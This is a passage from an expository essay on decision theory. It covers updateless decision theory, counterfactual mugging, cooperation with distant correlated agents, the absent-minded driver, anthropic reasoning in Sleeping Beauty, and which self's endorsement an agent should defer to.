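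People have no reliable way of working out these probabilities and have to guess. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai points out that UDT assumes an agent with access to its own source code, which lets it treat the link between its choice and another agent's as a well-defined mathematical problem. Oesterheld suggests looking at the reasons behind a choice, since you learn nothing from your own choice about people who don't share your reason for making it. If you cooperate because you accept superrationality, you learn nothing about nineteen opponents who make fun of it. A player called Dennis also gains nothing by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because a player called Dana who thought as he does would make an exception for Dana.

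Information about the other players can also remove the reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's examples, twenty similar people each decide whether to cooperate, which gives each of the others $2, or defect, which gets them $5 for themselves. They get $38 each if everyone cooperates and $5 each if everyone defects. You decide to cooperate and take your postcard to the post office, where a clerk who predicts these games almost perfectly tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect and offers you your card back. Cooperating will now leave you with $2 and defecting with $7, and your choice is no longer much evidence of what the others will do. But the clerk tells every player something similar, so nearly all of them defect.

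Before she visits the post office, an EDT agent has a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on anyone's endorsement. She loses that reason when she hears the prediction there. If she still posts the C, it is only because her self of ten minutes ago, who hadn't heard the prediction, would endorse it. Oesterheld thinks she should post it because she would have committed herself to ignore such predictions. His argument here is therefore the one from commitment, and the existence of the other players doesn't add a new one.

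### Agents in distant parts of the universe

Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth are often similar enough for superrational cooperation, and they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He is mainly interested in agents so far away that nobody could ever observe or affect them. He thinks the universe, or a multiverse, is probably large enough to contain a great many agents who think about these problems the way we do.

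Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world that has little of it left. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 unit by her values, or she can build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth nothing to her but 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Far away, an art lover lives in a world full of both art and suffering, and she could easily relieve the suffering. If the two reason alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence of the other's. Both do better by their own values if both are generous.

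The scheme doesn't require much similarity between any two agents. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of distant agents are not correlated with us at all on this question. If a billion agents are correlated with us, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more to cooperate. If one in a thousand of these ten million produces something the suffering reducer values at 100 units, she gains a million units. Even if another one in a thousand share her values and give up 1 unit each, as she does, she loses only about 10,000 units.

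The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is an illustration, not an estimate. The result's main assumption is that an agent's way of making decisions is largely independent of its values. If the only agents who decided as you do were near-copies who shared your values, you would have nothing to trade with them. Oesterheld illustrates this independence with a version of the game where twenty sadists play for hours of torturing someone. If they reason alike, cooperating gets each of them more hours, so good decision theory makes them more successful sadists without making them kinder. He also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter but have quite different values.

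This makes it plausible that agents with different values can decide alike, but it is weak evidence that beings with a different evolutionary history decide as we do, especially about a scheme this unusual. Carlsmith accepts that such influence is possible in principle, but suspects that anything people tried on this basis today would look very misguided in hindsight.

Cooperating with distant agents also requires some idea of what they want and some power to provide it. They must also care about what happens in our part of the universe, since otherwise nothing we do here can benefit them. This last condition excludes anyone who wants only money in his own bank account. Such a person can cooperate with a copy who can send him money, but he can't gain anything from an art lover who can never reach him.

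### Caring about a branch that did not happen

In the usual telling of counterfactual mugging, the version of you that would receive $10,000 doesn't exist. Even so, Stastny suggests in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* that you might care about what happens in its world for its own sake. You see heads and notice that things go well in the tails branch if and only if you are someone who pays.

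Let *w* be how much you care about a dollar in the tails branch compared with a dollar in your own. Once you have seen heads, paying is worth

−$100 + w × $10,000

If you care about both branches equally, *w* is 1 and paying is worth $9,900. This is twice the $4,950 it was worth before the toss, because you no longer multiply everything by one half. An agent who cares equally about the two branches therefore pays whenever an updateless agent who gave each branch an even chance would. Paying is still worthwhile if you care about a dollar in the other branch just over one-hundredth as much as a dollar in this one.

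*the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* contains a simplified model with the same structure. In one world, an agent decides whether to pay a predictor $10. In the other, the predictor gives the agent $100 if it would have paid. The agent cares about the two worlds equally "by fiat", so it pays, because paying yields a total of $90 across both worlds and refusing yields nothing.

Unlike the argument from commitment, this argument works even if you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. It doesn't require a real or imagined promise, but it does require you to accept, as an EDT agent does, that your choice has implications for what Omega does in the other branch. Stastny notes that the argument doesn't work for an orthodox CDT agent, who could care deeply about the tails branch and still refuse, because handing over $100 here doesn't cause anything to happen there.

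It is less clear what it means to care about the other branch. If you think it exists, perhaps because you accept the many-worlds interpretation, helping people there is no stranger than helping people in a distant galaxy. Stastny wonders in a footnote whether this counts as caring about a counterfactual world, and Nesov tried to exclude such cases when he set up the problem. If you think the branch doesn't exist, caring about it is more peculiar. Many people would buy insurance against a famine, but very few would send money, after a good harvest, to the people who would have starved if the rains had failed.

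Some people on LessWrong think that ordinary agents and updateless ones differ only in what they care about. When you update on seeing heads, you stop giving any weight to the tails branch. You would behave the same way if you still gave it a probability of one half but had become indifferent to everything in it. On this interpretation, neither paying nor refusing to pay is a mistake. But it gives you no reason to pay if, on reflection, you don't care about the tails branch.

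### When the other branch is impossible

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* presents a version of the problem that uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Omega asks you for $100 if the 10,000th digit of π is even. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. If you don't know the digit beforehand and consider odd and even equally likely, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with the coin.

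The digit turns out to be even. There is no possible world in which it is odd, so nobody receives the $10,000, and caring about other branches gives you no reason to pay. It could give you one if the outcome depended on a coin, because you might care about a world in which the coin landed the other way. The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether you should accept bargains that help copies of you in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after you have worked out that it is 4.

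Refusing also has a drawback, which the same writer illustrates with an AI that has to write its successor. The successor will face Omega's offer and will be able to calculate the digit, which the AI can't do. The AI calculates that a successor that pays is worth $4,950 more than one that refuses, so it should write one that pays. But if it gave the successor only its own concern for possible worlds, the successor would calculate the digit, see that the other branch was impossible, and keep the $100.

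Stastny describes a possible way round this. In other worlds, Omega may have made the opposite bet, paying when the digit is even and asking for money when it is odd. A version of you there might receive $10,000 because of what you do here. But this requires Omega's choice of bet to vary from world to world, and Stastny concedes that in many problems some fixed process will have chosen the mathematical fact.

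The argument from commitment and the argument from caring therefore cover different cases. For an EDT agent, they compare as follows:

| What decides whether Omega asks you to pay | An earlier commitment supports paying | Caring about the other branch supports paying |
|---|---|---|
| A coin, and you committed yourself before the toss | yes | yes |
| A coin, and you first hear of the game after the toss | no | yes |
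| A digit of π, and you committed yourself before learning it | yes | no |
| A digit of π that you have always known | no | no |

An updateless agent pays in the last case too if its prior gives the wrong digit enough weight.

### Acting on a preference of your own

Someone who pays Omega because she cares about the tails branch has a present reason to pay, so she isn't following the endorsement criterion. Her self in that branch would endorse the payment, but she would have paid without considering that. She is still "UDT-like" in the broader, behavioural sense.

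A small change to the story separates the two motives. Suppose that in the tails branch you became a monk who wants nothing to do with money, and that Omega's $10,000 would go to a hospital there. If you care about the patients in that branch, you would pay the $100 even if the monk is indifferent, but if you pay only when your other self would endorse it, you would keep the money.

She might instead care about the other self getting what it wants, as a father buys his daughter a trumpet because she wants one, though he would prefer a quiet house. Then the endorsement matters to her choice, but only because she already wants that self to have what it wants. Without that wish, she would refuse. The defender of present reasons who told the hitchhiker to keep his $100 need not object to her paying, provided he accepts that her choice is evidence of Omega's choice. Her case shows that people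 with certain values will act as updateless agents do, but not that another version's endorsement is a reason for people without those values.

### Versions that each want money for themselves

The argument also works only for some preferences. If you want hospitals to have more money, the tails self who receives $10,000 for hospitals has given you what you want. But if each of you wants money for himself, his $10,000 is no use to you. Indexical values like these refer to different things depending on who holds them, much as "here" refers to different places depending on who says it, so two versions with the same indexical values can want incompatible things. Stastny avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's preferences aren't indexical.

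Selfish copies can still cooperate in Carlsmith's prisoner's dilemma, because each expects to get a million dollars. In counterfactual mugging, however, the self who sees heads gets nothing in return for paying. The chance that you are Omega's simulation might change that, but this is a separate argument.

Indexical values can also put you in conflict with your future self. A comment under *Where do selfish values come from?*, another of Dai's posts, gives an example in which somebody is about to copy you. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. If you are selfish and could become either copy, you now hope the chooser will give two units to the other. But the chooser will also be selfish and will take the one unit. You would therefore want to make yourself less selfish before the copying. Dai calls values like these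 "not reflectively consistent", meaning roughly that an agent with such values would change them if it could.

Dai argues in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that UDT deals with this problem only by assuming it away. A UDT agent's utility function assigns a number to a complete description of what happens in the world. That description can include the fact that one copy gets $100 and another gets nothing, but it can't include the fact that the first copy is *me*. The function therefore can't express a preference for being the copy with the money, which humans seem to have.

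A selfish agent doesn't have to be indexical in this way. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai compares three designs:

- An agent that values only its own perceptions, such as the pleasure it feels. It refuses to pay Omega.
- An agent that starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. On seeing heads, it stops caring about its tails self, so it also refuses.
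- An agent whose utility function has contained, from the beginning, a detailed description of one individual to favour. If the description fits that individual in both branches, it can be selfish and still pay.

Dai doubts that humans are built in the last way, because nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain. A reader replied that the brain may not need one, since it could point to whichever person it belongs to, much as an address stored in a computer file refers to whatever is at that address on the same machine. This would explain how people favour themselves, but it doesn't settle whether "myself" includes the person I would have been if the coin had landed tails.

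If a person's selfishness developed through experience, Dai thinks she could become consistent either by stopping her present values from changing or by returning to the values she had before experience narrowed them. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. She might also keep her inconsistent way of deciding if a consistent one felt alien to her. Dai doesn't choose among these options.

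He has also considered an intermediate position, in which a person cares about the other branch but less than her own. He tests it by having Omega ask for $100 on heads and pay $101 on tails. A fully updateless agent pays, since the policy gains 50 cents on average. Someone who cares even 1% less about a dollar in the tails branch refuses, because *w*, the weight she gives that dollar relative to one in her own branch, must be more than 100/101. With the original $10,000 reward, she would pay.

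Dai suggests that such a person's concern for other people might stay as it was before the toss, while her concern for herself would change with what she observed. She would pay Omega the $100 if all the money in the $101 game belonged to a charity, but would keep it if the money was her own.

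## Acting while unsure which version you are

In the arguments so far, a woman who has heard that Omega's coin landed heads knows that she is the one who stands to lose $100. But Omega needs to find out what she would do, and it might do this by simulating her. If the simulation is good enough, whoever hears Omega's request can't tell whether she is the real woman or the simulated one, which may give her an ordinary reason to pay.

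Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $100, as before. If it lands tails, Omega runs one simulation of you, in which it says that the coin landed heads and asks for $100. If the simulated you pays, Omega gives the real you $10,000. Anyone who hears the request is therefore either the real you after heads or the simulated you after tails. Each side of the coin leads to exactly one request, so it seems fair to give each possibility a credence of one half. If you are real, paying costs you $100. If you are the simulation, paying causes Omega to give the real you $10,000. The expected value of paying is

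½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

The self before the toss reached the same figure, but a CDT agent can now reach it after hearing the request. Paying is worthwhile if her credence that she is the simulation is above 1 in 101. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* notes that this reasoning can work even for an orthodox CDT agent who first hears of the game after the toss. The arguments from commitment and from caring about the other branch both fail for her. But paying is best by her present beliefs, so she isn't following the endorsement criterion.

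The argument also slightly changes Nesov's story, in which Omega is perfectly honest. Here Omega tells the simulation that the coin landed heads when it landed tails. If Omega told the truth even to its simulations, anyone who heard "heads" would know she was real, and a CDT agent would keep her $100.

In Newcomb's problem, you might be the predictor's simulation of you. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer trace this idea to Radford Neal and Scott Aaronson, among others, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). If you are the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If you are real, taking only that box costs you $1,000. If you think these are equally likely, the expected gain from taking one box instead of both is $499,500 under causal decision theory (CDT). Cooper and colleagues suggest that this reasoning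 might apply even if the predictor runs no simulation, because perhaps you should treat anything you believe will act exactly as you do as a copy of yourself.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent can also lose track of her position without any predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The road has two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. The outcomes are:

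- he leaves at the first exit and ends up in a disastrous area: 0
- he leaves at the second exit and gets home: 4
- he passes both exits and spends the night at a motel: 1

If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at any exit he reaches. His expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

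This is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives him 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25.

He then sets off and reaches an exit, as he knew he would. Under his plan, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he should be 60% sure that he is at the first. Suppose he now reconsiders and picks a new *p* for this exit and any later one. Its value is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

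This is highest when *p* is 1/3, which is worth 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6. He therefore wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and still wants the same things. But a driver who continues only a third of the time should be 75% sure that he is at the first exit, which gives him a reason to revise again. The only plan he would have no reason to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. From the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 1.33 his original plan was worth.

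In Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the reply is that planning and acting involve different considerations but don't conflict. A driver at one exit can choose only what he does there. He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does now. The values are then:

- exiting: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- continuing: 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

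The driver gains nothing by departing from his plan. Aumann and colleagues add in *The Forgetful Passenger* that, in general, a decision that is best when planning is also best when acting.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) were not persuaded that this is the only reasonable way to think. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their response to critics, they ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event that tells him nothing about what he does at the other exit, where his circumstances are the same. They also criticise Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two independent agents, either of whom may come to an exit first. In Gilboa's game, one agent can always exit while the other always continues, which gives an average payoff of 2. A single driver who can't tell the exits apart can't achieve this.

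The dispute resembles the one between CDT and EDT because it is about whether a driver should hold his other choice fixed or let it vary with the present one. LessWrong's page *absent minded driver dilemma* treats the case as a relative of Newcomb's problem in which the correlation comes from bad memory. The causal reply allows the driver to follow his plan, but at an exit he is indifferent between continuing and leaving, so his present reasons don't favour the 2/3 plan over, say, always leaving. If he still randomises as planned, it may be because his self in the bar endorsed doing so.

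### Finding beliefs that fit the best plan

The causal reply also depends on the driver being 60% sure that he is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another way of forming this belief, which divides the probability of each complete journey equally among the exits it reaches. One journey in three ends at the first exit and the rest reach both, so the driver would be two-thirds sure that he is at the first. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would abandon his plan.

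Philosophers know these two ways of forming beliefs from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. *Thirders* weight each position by the number of times they expect it to arise, so Beauty gives heads a credence of 1/3. *Halfers* keep the credence in heads at 1/2 and divide the remaining 1/2 between the two tails awakenings.

The choice between them matters in an example from Cooper and colleagues, where Newcomb's predictor is right only 75% of the time. We can imagine that she tosses a coin. On heads she fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails she simulates you and fills it if the simulation takes one box. A thirder has a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation, and a halfer has a credence of 1/4. With the usual sums, CDT recommends one box on either belief. But suppose the transparent box holds $400,000.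 Before the prediction, the better plan is to take one box, which is worth $750,000 on average, whereas taking both is worth $650,000. CDT then compares the two acts as follows:

- for a thirder, taking one box is worth ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000, or about $67,000 more than taking both
- for a halfer, it is worth ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000, or $50,000 less

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that thirder beliefs and causal reasoning never give an agent a reason to depart from the best plan, provided that every chooser in the problem is the agent herself. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends to predictors and to people who merely resemble the agent. Their model has three steps:

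1. The agent adopts a policy, which gives a probability to each act.
2. A *dependence function* converts her policy into a policy for each "dependant", meaning a part of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, whose behaviour depends on hers.
3. The dependants act in turn according to their policies until the problem ends and the agent receives a payoff.

A policy's ex ante value is the expected payoff given that the agent adopts it. A CDT agent instead considers changing one act at the position she might be in, while everything else stays as it would be under her policy. A policy is acceptable under CDT if an agent who expects to follow it can't gain by such a change, which is a form of the ratifiability test.

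Cooper and colleagues' main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. She would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore think of herself as one of seven choosers, six of them simulated by Theodora, and assign a credence of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

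With these beliefs, CDT permits the best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19. It also permits two others: always defecting, worth 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy available. An agent who expects to follow the 36% policy can't gain by changing any single act, so CDT gives her no reason to abandon it.

Cooper and colleagues describe several ways to construct suitable beliefs. An exact model with simulations is possible only when the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If the function is only continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as we like. Some sequence of policies that CDT accepts in the approximate problems then approaches the best policies in the original problem. If the function is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no jumps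 or sharp corners, a model needs to be accurate only for small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow.

Their most general method, *Generalised Generalised Thirding*, does not need simulations. The agent's credence that she is a given dependant depends on how often she expects it to act and on a weight for how its behaviour responds to small changes in her policy. In another version of the twins' problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five. If her policy is to cooperate with probability p, Theodora's chance of cooperating on each occasion is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. No finite number of simulations can reproduce a square root. Under the general method, Dorothea can have a credence of 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora. Cooperating then gains her 3 × 0.2 × 5/6 − 2 × 1/6, or 1/6, so she cooperates, which is also the best policy ex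 ante.

The central theorem is that, with these beliefs, CDT accepts a policy exactly when the ex ante value has no upward slope toward any act. A best policy always meets this condition, but so does the 36% policy, because it is at the bottom of a dip in the value curve, where the slope is zero. An appendix extends the result to agents who can make different observations by applying the method to each observation separately.

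The proofs assume that dependants who randomise do so independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary. The dependence function must also be continuous, and the general method requires it to be differentiable. A predictor who fills the box only for people certain to take one box would break the continuity condition, because the slightest chance that they won't would abruptly change what she does. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with such a jump, CDT rejects the single best policy under every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The theory must allow for the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist, and it must give no credence to positions that can't arise.

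The theorem shows that a causal agent can often justify the best plan, but it is less clear that she should hold the beliefs this justification requires. In the square-root problem, the method based on small departures gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 that she is herself, while the general method gives her 1/6. Both lead her to cooperate. A person who wanted to know whether she was Dorothea would expect a single answer, so these numbers look more like weights chosen to produce the right decision than beliefs about who she is.

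### When the simulation is not quite you

An agent who takes her credences at face value still has to consider what Omega would simulate. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that simulating a large mind, such as a superintelligence, takes a lot of computation. Omega might use a coarse simulation instead, which would probably give different answers from the full version. An agent whose thoughts are more detailed than a coarse simulation's could be might conclude that she is real.

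The simulation might also have different goals from the real agent. In an example from the same essay, an agent wants paperclips, but Omega simulates a version of it that wants staplers. Omega can still learn what the agent's way of reasoning leads to, but neither version cares about benefiting the other. This mainly affects CDT agents, since an EDT agent could still treat its choice as evidence of what the other version does. The $4,950 likewise depends on the simulation wanting the real person to be richer. If it wants money only for itself, it gains nothing by paying, and a CDT agent with those preferences has no reason to pay, whichever version it is.

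The argument also may not cover the bet on a digit of π. Once you have worked out that the digit is even, you could be in a simulation only if Omega can make you believe a false calculation. A simulator might manage this with a digit you can't easily check, but it would have more trouble convincing you that 2 + 2 = 5.

Some combinations of decision theory and self-locating belief also lead to guaranteed losses. The version of Beauty who lost $4.97 whichever way the coin landed was a thirder who followed EDT. A halfer who follows CDT can also lose either way. Each time she wakes, she will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails, because she thinks heads and tails are equally likely and considers only the current bet. But she makes this bet once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, which is why Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet with these payoffs against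 halfer beliefs. If she also accepts a bet on Sunday that loses $1.50 on heads and wins $1.60 on tails, she loses 40 cents overall either way.

### Deciding without self-locating probabilities

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) takes troubles like these as a sign that probability is the wrong tool for such cases. The usual interpretations of probability don't favour thirders or halfers. If Beauty goes through the experiment many times, the coin lands heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of her awakenings occur in those experiments, and either fraction could count as the frequency of heads. Her behaviour doesn't reveal her beliefs either, because a halfer who follows EDT generally makes the same choices as a thirder who follows CDT.

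Armstrong therefore asks what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants money only for a cause that all her awakenings share. On Sunday, she can work out that a policy of buying at a price of £*x* earns the cause

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

so she should buy at any price below about 67p. If she cares instead about the average welfare of her copies, counting each awakening as a different person, the policy is worth ½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x), or ½ − x, and she should pay no more than 50p. A thirder would ordinarily pay up to 67p and a halfer up to 50p, but these two Beauties differ only in what they care about. Both use one half for the coin.

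The argument relies on three principles:

- An agent can commit her future selves to a decision, unless they forget the commitment or want different things.
- How a problem came about is irrelevant if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same.
- Two problems call for the same decisions if the agents' choices are linked in the same way and lead to the same payoffs for each of them.

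The principle about how a problem came about also covers people who didn't exist beforehand and so couldn't have made a plan. Suppose a machine creates one woman if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Armstrong thinks they should choose as though an earlier self had made a plan. In support, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and can pay to get those memories back while she decides. It seems she shouldn't pay, because the memories contain nothing relevant to her decision. This is a better argument for hypothetical commitments than any appeal to promises, but it won't convince someone who thinks it matters whether a commitment was actually made.

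Selfish copies also need the principle about linked choices, because they disagree about who should get the money. Armstrong expects causal decision theorists to object that the principle already assumes evidential reasoning. He answers that selfish agents, including causal ones, would want everyone to follow it.

Armstrong's full theory, *anthropic decision theory*, also covers agents who aren't identical. It uses *self-confirming linkings*, which are claims about how two agents' decisions are related that come true if both agents believe them. "We will both choose the same way" can be such a claim. Identical agents couldn't make "we will choose in opposite ways" come true by believing it, because they would respond to it identically. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities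 of the different worlds. In Omega's game with the simulation, agents who shared a goal could calculate the $4,950 from the coin's odds, without estimating the chance that they were simulated.

Armstrong regards his theory as the anthropic version of UDT and doesn't claim it is the ideal decision theory. It lacks a rule for dividing the gains when non-identical agents could cooperate in several ways, each favouring a different agent.

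### UDT as the last theory standing

The trouble that self-locating probabilities cause might be a reason to be updateless. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* presents this as the end of a longer process of elimination. Someone might first reject CDT because it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She might then reject EDT over the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. She returns to EDT when she hears the "tickle defence": she can already feel the desire, so giving in to it tells her nothing more about her genes. But she may reject EDT again over XOR blackmail, in which an accurate predictor sends her a letter demanding money only if either her house has termites or she will pay, but not both. Paying is then evidence that her house has no termites, though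 it has no effect on whether they are there.

She would solve many of these problems by becoming "Son of X", which means committing herself in advance to the plans her theory recommends. But she still wouldn't pay in a bet on a digit of π that she has always known. The essay doesn't treat this as a decisive failure, because someone who knows that the world with the reward is impossible could equally say that you win by keeping the money.

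Its author, Stastny, puts more weight on the case against anthropic reasoning. He thinks such reasoning is dubious and can lead to various sure losses, and that the argument for UDT gets most of its force from the fact that UDT avoids it. A UDT agent doesn't need to decide whether it is the real payer or the simulation, since it picks one policy for both.

The two Beauties' losses don't count against every theory that updates, because a thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT would both turn down the waking bets that ruined them. DiGiovanni also denies that a loss by Sunday's standards shows that Beauty chose badly after waking. A commenter on Stastny's essay adds that anyone who forms beliefs about the world must face the underlying question of how likely they were to find themselves existing if a given hypothesis were true.

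Stastny considers it an open question whether anthropic reasoning can be saved, and how updateless to be if it can't. With UDT, you don't have to ask which version you are, but you still need prior probabilities, and the failures of other theories don't show which priors to use.

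## Which version's endorsement should count

Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega asks you for $50,000 instead of $100, while the reward on tails is still $10,000. Your self in the tails branch bears none of the cost, so he still wants you to pay, and he would want you to pay even a million dollars. Your self before the toss would endorse paying only if the price was below $10,000. On average, the policy of paying gains 50 cents at a price of $9,999 and loses $20,000 at a price of $50,000.

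The endorsement criterion permits an act whenever another version of you endorses it, so it permits handing over the $50,000 for the sake of the tails self. It would also permit almost anything else. For nearly any act, however foolish, we can describe one branch in which Omega rewards the people who would do it and another in which Omega rewards the people who would refuse. Some version of you then endorses each choice, so the criterion permits both.

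Versions of you therefore conflict, and you need a rule for choosing among them. The self before the toss is an attractive choice because he considers both branches. If the heads and tails selves vote, and you weight each one's gain or loss by the probability of his branch, you get the same calculation he makes, ½ × $10,000 minus half the price. But the vote needs those probabilities, and each self in the two branches is certain of a different result.

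### Copies that must choose differently

Even when versions of you want the same thing, you may still not know what to do. In the example that led Wei Dai to revise UDT, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. You are copy 1. Each of you picks option A or B without talking to the other. If you pick different options, you each get $10, and if you pick the same one, you get nothing.

Copy 2 would be equally happy for you to take A while it takes B or to take B while it takes A. So would the self who existed before the copying. If you asked either for advice, you would learn only that you should do something different from your copy.

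UDT 1.0 does no better, because it evaluates one answer at a time. If it assumes that the copies' answers always match, A and B both look worthless. If it assumes that they always differ, both look worth $10, so it may as well say A. But the other copy runs the same program and also says A, so they get nothing. Tossing coins would earn them $5 each on average.

UDT 1.1 sets its number aside and compares whole policies:

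- both copies take A: $0
- both copies take B: $0
- copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B: $10 each
- copy 1 takes B and copy 2 takes A: $10 each

Two policies tie for best, so endorsement can't decide between them. Since the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way, perhaps by taking whichever policy comes first in a list. Each copy then looks up what that policy prescribes for its number. McAllister specifies the candidate policies as a set, which has no first member, so a programmer would still have to add the order.

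Players with different code might not break ties the same way. Most English speakers would pair 1 with A and 2 with B. But if Omega labelled the players with a spade and a club, a bridge player would probably put the spade first and someone who went by the alphabet would put the club first, so both might take A.

Functional decision theory has a related weakness, at least in the version Yudkowsky and Soares first published. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* illustrates this weakness with a prisoner's dilemma between two clones of a deterministic agent, where one clone learns that it is a guard and the other that it is an inmate.

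| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

An FDT agent chooses as though it were setting its decision procedure's output for exactly the observations it has made. The guard therefore considers only the procedure's output for guards and treats the inmate's act as fixed. It defects, because that gains it 2 if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate doesn't. The inmate reasons the same way and defects too. Before learning its role, however, the agent could expect 3.5 from a policy of cooperating in both roles, 0.5 from cooperating in only one, and −0.5 from defecting in both. A reader pointed out that a footnote in the original FDT paper allows a version in which the agent chooses policies instead of acts, and the post now accepts that this version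 avoids the problem.

In this game, unlike the one with A and B, the other player's endorsement gives you an answer, because each clone wants the other to cooperate whatever it does itself.

### Common ancestors and logical ancestors

One proposal is to defer to the *last common ancestor* of the versions, the most recent self from whom they all descend. For the heads and tails selves, this is you just before the toss, and for two copies it is you just before the copying. This self knows what the versions have in common but nothing that would lead it to favour one of them. It would endorse paying Omega $100 but not $50,000. Agents who never shared a past self would have to find something else in their history that both would think to consult, as two Christians might each ask what Jesus would do.

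The proposal is awkward if the fork is old. Suppose a mathematician of forty learns that Omega tossed its coin when she was five. The last common ancestor of her heads and tails selves is a child who has never heard of probability. Some people think she should instead consult a *logical* ancestor, an imagined self who has her present understanding but hasn't seen the evidence. She would ask what chance she would give tails if nobody had told her the result, and answer using all the statistics she knows. They argue that versions can cooperate only if they can predict each other, and a child who doesn't know what a normal distribution is can't predict an adult who reasons with one.

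Others reply that even distant versions of a person are somewhat alike, and that UDT is supposed to cover dealings with other people, who differ from us in many ways. That may be so, but slight similarity is often not enough, as the 75% threshold in the earlier prisoner's dilemma showed.

The choice of ancestor matters when Omega bets on a digit of π. Your self before the calculation would endorse paying, but your logical ancestor knows all the mathematics you know, including that the digit is even, so it would tell you to keep your money.

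You could also think of choosing a judge as the main decision. An updateless agent has to decide how much of its knowledge to set aside. Setting knowledge aside in effect makes it a different, more ignorant agent, so it is also deciding whose decisions to follow. On this view, the judge needn't be a past self. It could be a moral principle, or a set of beliefs that you and a stranger both know you share, as long as it is definite enough to settle a choice. The view also implies that you should choose the judge on its merits, before you find out what it requires you to do.

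That condition is necessary, because someone who had seen heads and could compare the judges' verdicts would pick a judge who let him keep the $100. But it doesn't tell him which judge to pick. He has an interest in the result because he has already seen heads, and if he lets the person he was before the toss choose the judge, he has already picked that earlier self as a judge.

UDT in its pure form uses the most ignorant judge of all, a self who has observed nothing. Such a self has no observations to bias it towards one branch, but it may be unable to work out the best response to everything it could ever observe, or even to write that policy down. With a reward of $10,000, the candidates give these verdicts:

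| Judge | Coin, price $100 | Coin, price $50,000 | Digit of π, price $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your self in the branch with the reward | pay | pay | pay, if an impossible self can endorse anything |
| Your actual self just before the toss or the calculation | pay | refuse | pay |
| Your logical ancestor | pay | refuse | refuse |
| A self who has observed nothing | depends on its prior | depends on its prior | depends on its prior |

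### What an ignorant judge costs

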